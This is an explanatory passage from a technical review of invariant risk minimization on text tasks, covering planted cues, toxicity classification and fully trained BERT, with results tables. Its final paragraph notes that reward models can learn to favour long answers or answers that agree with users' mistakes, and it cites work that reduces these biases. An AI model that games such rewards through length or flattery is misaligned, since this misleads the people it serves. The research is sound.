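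Grunenwald and colleagues had again flipped 25% of the training labels, because otherwise a model could predict the profession from the rest of the biography too well to need gender. The 35-point average gain therefore applies to a task they had deliberately made harder. The test set contained only male nurses and female physicians, so it can't show how much accuracy IRM lost on female nurses or male physicians.

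The gain can also be smaller with more classes. When Choe and colleagues divided the MNIST digits into two classes, IRMv1 beat ERM by 48.0 points on reversed colours. With ten classes, the gain was 19.4 points.

### How different the environments must be

Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the gap between environments while keeping the cue's average strength fixed. For label-dependent inserted words and for selection, the cue agreed with the label 85% of the time on average, so a 20-point gap meant 75% in one environment and 95% in the other. With no gap, IRM did no better than ERM. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the cue, and accuracy on the reversed cue tended to rise as the gap widened. This agrees with what Choe and colleagues found on Colored MNIST.

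A small gap is useful only if there is enough data to measure it reliably. The book-review task has 40,000 training texts per environment, so the measured gap would typically be off by about 0.25 points by chance. With 500 texts per environment, the typical error would be 2.3 points, enough to hide a real gap of 2 points.

Dranker and colleagues found a similar dependence on data in a fully trained model. With small training sets, ERM beat IRM on both natural cues. For word overlap, IRM beat ERM only with the largest training set they tried. IRM also did better when more of the examples contained the cue. With less data, some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy even on the training data, a failure that is easy to notice before anyone uses the model.

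In all these experiments, the researchers knew the cue and built the environments to expose it. Someone who only has texts from several sources can't set the gap between environments and may not know whether there is one. IRM can do worse than the baseline when the sources aren't designed this way, as it did on most WILDS datasets.

### A larger penalty and its price

The actor-name test shows what happens as the penalty grows. Grunenwald and colleagues put an actor's name into 5% of a set of film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The name matched the review's label 100% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other.

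They tested each review in its original form, with the agreeing name, and with the misleading name. The first column of figures shows accuracy over all three forms. The last two show how many points of accuracy the model lost when the misleading name was inserted.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, penalty weight 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
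| IRM, 25 | 74.0% | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| IRM, 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

The best overall gain was 0.6 points, within the variation between runs. With IRM, overall accuracy barely changed at a weight of 10 and fell at 100. This average combines large changes in opposite directions. At a weight of 100, IRM raised accuracy with misleading names from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it with agreeing names from 87.0% to 72.6% and on the original reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%.

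The average over the two classes is misleading too. Grunenwald and colleagues summarise reliance on the names by averaging the two accuracy losses, which gives 18.6 points for ERM and only 4.9 for IRM at a weight of 100. The IRM figure is small partly because a loss and a gain cancel. Putting Morgan Freeman into a negative review still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while putting Adam Sandler into a positive one now raised it by 5.1. The average absolute effect is smallest at a weight of 75, at about 6 points.

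The researchers suspect that the frozen language model already associated the two names with different things, so one penalty weight could not suit both. The best weight also varied a lot between tasks. After comparing accuracies on the reversed cue, they used a weight of 100 for the nine planted cues. For the biographies, they used 1,000.

### A stable feature that is not the core feature

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, tested IRM on a cue with social consequences. They trained a linear classifier to detect toxic online comments, using comments from the same source as CivilComments. Whether a comment was about a particular group agreed with its toxicity label 80% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. In a second version, they also gave the classifier an explicit flag for the group. The table shows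 accuracy on the reversed test:

| Group | ERM | IRM | ERM with flag | IRM with flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 48.2% | 58.1% | 38.8% | 56.0% |
| Muslims | 48.6% | 57.0% | 40.2% | 55.5% |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7% | 60.5% | 41.3% | 58.4% |
| People with a mental illness or learning disability | 63.0% | 62.5% | 47.0% | 56.8% |

Without the flag, IRM gained 5–10 points for three groups and nothing for the fourth. It lost 3–6 points on comments with the training mix. The flag made the cue easier to use, and IRM's lead grew to 10–17 points because ERM relied on the flag more. Like Choe and colleagues, Adragna and colleagues tuned their models with data from the reversed test.

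IRM also narrowed the gap in error rates between comments about Black people and other comments. Under ERM, the rates of false alarms and missed toxic comments differed by an average of 50 percentage points between the two sets. IRM reduced this difference to 30 points, which is still large.

IRM's remaining accuracy probably came from the length of the comments rather than their content. Adragna and colleagues represented each comment by either the sum or the mean of its word vectors. The two point in the same direction, but only the sum grows with the length of the comment. With sums, IRM scored 62.3% on the reversed test. With means, it scored 50%, the same as guessing, even on comments with the training mix. The researchers conclude that IRM had relied on length, which happened to predict toxicity equally well in both environments.

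This evidence is indirect. Means are also much smaller than sums, so a penalty on large weights would make them harder for a classifier to use alongside the group flag, which these runs included. But the explanation is plausible, and it points to a weakness, since length may be a stable predictor across these environments and still fail on a site that limits comment length.

### Fully trained language models

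Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer, which can't memorise tens of thousands of texts. The invariance penalty has little effect once a model has memorised its training texts, as a large network can. The researchers name fully trained models as a next step.

The 2026 study behind *DeconDTN-Toolkit* trained all of BERT on texts from two sources at a time, such as clinical notes from two institutions. The label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and this ratio reversed in the test. The researchers did not use the reversed data to choose settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy, where a group is a combination of label and source:

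| Task | ERM | IRM | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | 83% | 85% | 87% |
| Death in hospital, from clinical notes | 37% | 40% | 47% |
| Hate speech | 51% | 51% | 61% |

IRM gained 2 points on average, less than the variation between runs. Downsampling, which discards training texts until source and label are unrelated, gained 8 points.

The choice of environments probably limited IRM's gains. Each source formed its own environment, and the source was the cue, so the cue never varied within an environment. A model could therefore satisfy the IRM penalty by recognising the source, as in the three-colour version of Colored MNIST. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem in their nine main tests by including texts with agreeing and misleading cues in every environment. The datasets were also small, with about 1,700 to 7,000 texts each, including test texts.

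Researchers can also aim for invariance when training the language model itself. A 2022 attempt by Peyrard and others, cited by Grunenwald and colleagues, showed clearer benefits in controlled tests of bias removal than on broad collections of text.

Reward models are a more recent setting for the same problem. They score a language model's answers so that developers can train it towards answers people prefer. According to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), a reward model can learn to favour long answers, or answers that agree with a user's mistakes, because such answers got high ratings in its training data. The paper adds a causal penalty to the reward model's training and reports that both biases decreased. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) first tries to isolate the features that reflect real preferences, then trains on those alone. *Factored Causal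 Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also aims to reduce reliance on length and style. These papers propose their own methods, so their gains can't be credited to IRM.
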